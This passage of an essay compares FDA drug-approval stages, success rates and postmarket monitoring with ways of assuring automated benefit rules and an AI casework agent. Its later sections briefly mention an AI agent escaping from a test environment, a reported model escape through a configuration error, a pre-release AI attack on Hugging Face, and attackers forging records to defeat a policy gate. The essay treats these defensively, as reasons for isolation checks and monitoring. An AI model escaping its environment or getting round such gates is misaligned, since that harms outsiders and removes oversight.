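The success rates for 2014 to 2023 come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 47 reach phase 2, 13 reach phase 3, and 7 reach the FDA's review, which nearly all of them pass. The FDA gives different rates for the three phases (70, 33, and 25 to 30 per cent), but multiplying them gives almost the same overall rate. The full analysis, Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, puts the overall success rate at 19.1 per cent for blood disorders and 4.5 per cent for respiratory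 diseases.

A low success rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. The phase 1 rate fell from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to below 40 per cent in the latest three-year period. Norstella attributes part of the fall to better early measurements, which let companies abandon a weak drug before they pay for a large trial. An office should likewise be pleased if its model checker rejects most first drafts of a decision rule.

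Success in one phase is also a weak predictor of success in the next. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 per cent of drugs that small companies developed with the help of AI recently passed phase 1, well above the rate for comparable drugs, but that they did no better than the others in phase 2. There are few such drugs, and industry-wide success rates did not change from the previous year.

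### One trial or two

According to the FDA page, companies should have data from two large, controlled trials before they apply to sell a drug. But 66 per cent of the new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 relied on a single trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the most common number of studies per approval has been one since 2017.

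In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner and the head of its centre for biological products announced that a single trial would become the default for drug approval, provided the company also had confirmatory evidence, such as knowledge of how the drug works. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, concede that a second trial has a strong statistical purpose. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one trial by luck, but only about a 0.06 per cent chance of passing two (0.025 × 0.025). They argue that this added protection matters less when scientists already have good reason to think that the drug works.

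How much a successful trial tells us about a drug depends on how likely the drug was to work beforehand. Take a hypothetical trial that passes 90 per cent of working drugs and 2.5 per cent of useless ones. If only one in ten of the drugs in trials works, a drug that has passed one trial has a 20 per cent chance of being useless, and a second success reduces this to less than 1 per cent. If knowledge of the mechanism means that half of the drugs in trials work, the chance is less than 3 per cent after a single success. The weak point, as in Zhao and colleagues' calculation for software, is that the starting belief may be too generous.

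The policy is less settled than the announcement suggested. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* reports that both officials have since left the FDA. Under the agency's revised draft guidance, one trial with confirmatory evidence is a routine way to win approval, but not explicitly the default.

### Matching the stages

By order alone, model checking would correspond to phase 1, proof to phase 2 and red-teaming to phase 3. This captures something real, because in both sequences a product that fails an early, inexpensive stage goes no further. But phases 1 to 3 all take place in people, and a proof involves nobody. Matching the stages by what they examine gives a different result:

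| Drug approval | Nearest counterpart for the benefit rules | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Model checking and proof | A proof covers every case in the model, while animal tests cover only the animals used |
| Phase 1 | Red-teaming, in part | Both push a product to its limits, but a red team can work on a test copy |
| Phases 2 and 3 | None | No claimant has yet been subject to the rules |
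| FDA review | The release decision | The official works for the office that wrote the rules |
| Phase 4 | Monitoring of the assumptions in the safety case | The office can monitor every case, not just a sample |

The model stands in for the benefits office, much as an animal stands in for a patient in drug testing. The FDA warns that animal and laboratory research is no substitute for studying what a drug does in the human body, and the same caution applies to a proof about a model. The modeller has the advantage of being able to add a missing detail to the model and search it again the same afternoon.

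The burden of proof carries over easily. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and that it works, so the FDA can keep the drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous. The official who decides on the benefit rules can likewise refuse to release them if a document is missing.

Costs also rise from stage to stage, much as they do in drug approval. Prasad and Makary put the cost of one large trial at 30 to 150 million dollars, so a company saves a lot of money by dropping a bad drug in phase 1. An office saves time by searching a model before anyone attempts a proof, although AI agents that write proofs may soon make the proof cheaper than a skilled red team. However, the number of people exposed rises only in the drug trials.

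The FDA can also stop a trial with a "clinical hold" if the trial exposes participants to unreasonable risk, the investigators are unqualified, the information for volunteers is misleading, or there is too little information about the risks. By that last standard, a model checker running out of memory would be a reason to hold the benefit rules, even if it had found no fault. Holds are rare, because the FDA more often sends comments that help the company improve its plan. The FDA's independence is harder to copy inside an office, because internal reviewers are employees, as are the senior OpenAI staff who can veto a training run.

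### Samples, models and chosen attacks

Participants in a drug trial are supposed to resemble the drug's future patients, so if 2 per cent of them get a rash, researchers can estimate how many future patients will get one. Neither a proof nor a red-team attack supports such an estimate, because a proof is about a model and attackers deliberately choose unusual cases. If an office has a proof, and model checking and red-teaming have found no faults, it still doesn't know what share of claimants will wrongly lose money.

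The best reply is that samples miss rare harms, which is exactly what a proof does not do. The table gives the chance that a trial includes at least one person who suffers a given side effect, with sizes typical of the three phases:

| Side effect strikes one person in | 50 people | 500 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 99% | Above 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 39% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 26% |

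Even these figures are optimistic, because some participants do not receive the drug and doctors may not connect a single illness with it. By contrast, a model checker finds a fault that affects one case in a billion as surely as one that affects one in two, as long as the model contains the fault.

Samples can also be unrepresentative, since researchers may exclude people who will later take the drug. According to The Hospitalist, most trials on which the FDA bases its approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Proofs and samples therefore miss different things, which is a good reason to use both.

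A repeated trial is easier to interpret than another stage of the pipeline. Two trials with separate patients give a useless drug two chances to fail, whereas model checking, proof and red-teaming may all rely on the same mistaken specification. But trials can share mistakes too, and Prasad and Makary point out that even four studies can mislead if each compares the new drug with a poor alternative.

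The pipeline has no equivalent of a controlled trial, which compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, and so can show whether the drug does any good. A set of benefit rules could pass all three methods and still treat claimants worse than the caseworkers did, if nobody had written a property about it. A controlled trial could also provide the kind of evidence that Hinton wants from AI companies.

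### A limited trial on live cases

The benefits office could fill the gap with a trial of its own, after the red team has finished:

1. The rules run on live cases and record what they would do, while caseworkers make the real decisions.
2. The rules suspend 50 accounts, but an official telephones each claimant before her money stops.
3. The rules suspend 500 accounts without this call, and an official telephones every claimant within a day and restores any payment that should not have stopped.
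4. The office assigns several thousand cases at random, half to the rules and half to caseworkers, and compares the two groups for wrongful suspensions, delays and unpaid rent.

The second and third steps count suspensions because a case that never comes near a suspension tests very little. The fourth step should continue until the rules have produced enough suspensions to support the office's intended claim. Under the 3/n limit, 3,000 suspensions without an error would still be consistent with up to 200 wrongful suspensions among 200,000 a year.

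The earlier proof changes how the office should read the trial results. Doctors expect a drug to have some side effects, so they count them and weigh them against the benefits. But if engineers have proved that no suspension comes before a recorded delivery, a single counterexample in the trial shows that an assumption is false or that the code differs from the model. The office doesn't need to estimate a rate, and the trial should stop until somebody knows the cause. The proof doesn't cover letters that were recorded as delivered but never arrived, so the office can set a limit on those in advance.

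Consent is harder to copy from drug trials, because people volunteer for those, while someone who depends on benefits is not free to refuse if refusing delays her money. The office can let claimants choose a caseworker without any penalty, but the sample will then be less representative, since those who distrust computers will drop out. The office can also repay lost benefits, but repayment comes too late for someone who has already lost her home.

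A live trial also provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. Fraudsters may not notice a trial of 500 cases, and those who do may save their best method for the full release.

### Stated uses and adapting opponents

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses. Under the law quoted by Mondaq, the evidence must show that the drug works "under the conditions of use" given in its labelling. A drug also has a stated dose. A general-purpose language model has no particular set of uses and no stated dose, so no trial could cover everything that people will do with it.

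This objection is much weaker against the benefit rules, which have one use. Approving an AI agent for casework only would also give it a kind of label, which a policy gate can enforce. The gate can block tools that casework doesn't need and limit the agent to, say, 100 suspensions a day, the equivalent of a dose. A drug's label cannot physically prevent a doctor from prescribing the drug for something else. This reply does not help with the language model itself, which other customers will use in other ways. A regulator of such models has to test for particular dangerous abilities, as the US executive order of June 2026 does for hacking.

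Attackers change their methods to defeat a gate, whereas patients' bodies do not change to defeat a drug. Last year's red-team report may therefore be worth little today. Medicine has a partial parallel in bacteria, which evolve resistance to antibiotics. The FDA includes a microbiologist in the review team for antimicrobial drugs to assess how different classes of microbes respond.

Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through mutation and selection, but an attacker can study a gate, find a flaw in it and publish the method the same day. No laboratory can test an antibiotic against bacteria that don't exist yet, whereas a proof that the gate blocks every suspension without a notice covers even attacks nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. An attacker might break one of them, for example by forging the record of the notice. The office should therefore repeat its attacks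 on the assumptions at fixed intervals, even if neither the rules nor the code has changed.

### Harm before release

An AI system can do damage before anyone decides to release it, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Drug regulation also covers the period before release, since the FDA's control starts before the first person takes the drug. The equivalent for AI would be to require permission before any test in which a system could affect the outside world. The obvious trigger would be giving the system access to the internet or to real accounts.

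One remaining difference is who a test can harm. A dangerous drug in phase 1 mainly threatens the volunteers, who number at most about 100 and have agreed to take part, but an agent that escapes from a test can harm any number of outsiders who have never heard of it. The office should therefore want the same kind of evidence that the test environment is isolated as it would want for a release. "No connection leads from the test machine to the internet" is a safety property, and engineers can model check it against the network's settings. They also have to confirm that the settings they checked are the ones in use, since a configuration error let an OpenAI model out in September 2026.

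### Harms that appear after approval

Drug approval also misses many safety risks. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, they found 123 safety events that came to light only after approval, affecting 71 of the products (32 per cent). Half of the affected products had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval.

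Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, so they do not mean that the FDA should have rejected the 71 products. Another 61 were new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and 59 were official safety messages. Withdrawals are also rare in Canada, where *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of the 528 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2 per cent, later left the market.

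A newer study gives a higher figure, but it counts more kinds of event. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020, based on indirect signs of benefit. By April 2025, 36 of them (69 per cent) had a new safety action, half of them within 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23 per cent) had an event of the kinds they counted. The newer figure is therefore not evidence that approval has become less reliable.

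*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases, also shows that the rate of safety problems depends on how they are defined. About 69 per cent of the drugs had a later change to their safety labelling, but only 14.5 per cent had a serious one. One of the serious cases was Iclusig, which can cause life-threatening blood clots. Its marketing stopped in 2013 and resumed two months later because its benefits outweighed the risk for a narrow group of patients. An office could respond similarly to a fault in its rules by returning one group of claimants to caseworkers and leaving the rules in force for everyone else.

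Active monitoring probably helps to detect harm, as Mooghali and colleagues suggest. Among the cancer drugs, they found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 whose required follow-up studies included a safety analysis, compared with 24 of the other 39. Alternatively, the FDA may have demanded these analyses for drugs it already had doubts about.

If trials on thousands of people miss harms this often, an office that has tested its rules only without claimants has even more reason to keep monitoring them after deployment. It also has less time to catch a harm, because a new rule can apply to every claimant on its first day, whereas doctors prescribe a new drug to one patient after another. But the office can correct the rule for everyone overnight and, if it logged the decisions, find each person affected.

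### Approving changes in advance

A drug's formula normally stays the same after approval, but software changes often, and an AI system can behave differently after retraining. The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices, which are a closer comparison than drugs. By June 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing such devices after sale. Makers generally lock the software after authorisation and change it only through controlled updates.

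The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes when it first applies. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan:

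- A description of the changes the maker may carry out.
- A protocol for making and testing each change, with the criteria it has to meet.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Its makers carried out the update under a plan from the original authorisation. They had to retrain the program on one set of patients and test it on others. The new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease in people who have it and ruling it out in people who don't. It also had to do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

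A test that an update is "no worse" than the previous version usually tolerates a small loss. If each update may lose one percentage point, ten updates could lose ten points without failing a test. A fixed target prevents this for the whole population, but a group's results could still decline gradually if they are compared only with the previous version's. The benefits office should therefore set fixed limits for groups such as disabled claimants as well as for everyone together.

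The main weakness of these plans is that they cover only changes that somebody foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* makes this point about a proposal to introduce such plans into EU device law, and notes that makers of innovative systems often cannot predict how those systems will change. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, a change needs no new assessment if the provider defined it during the first one, but the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

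For some changes, proof works better than any method available to Fibresolve's makers. Suppose the benefits office expects the legislature to change the 14-day period claimants have to reply. An engineer can represent the number of days with a symbol and prove that, for any number, no suspension comes before the period ends. The plan can then permit any period from 14 to 60 days, and the office only has to check that the code uses the new number correctly. Fibresolve's makers have to test each new version on patients' data, because no theorem covers all the versions that retraining might produce.

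A new language model in the agent would need that kind of testing too. The plan could permit a replacement if the gate stays the same and the new model meets fixed limits on past cases that neither model has seen. A new ground for suspending people should fall outside the plan and go through the whole procedure, because nobody has yet written the properties it must satisfy.

The plan also has to deal with unintended changes. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of harmful incidents cannot capture a device that slowly gets worse, because gradual decline is not a reportable event. The benefits office could miss a similar decline if the share of undelivered letters rose by a tenth of a percentage point each month. No single month's rise would look alarming, so the plan should set a fixed level at which automatic suspensions stop.
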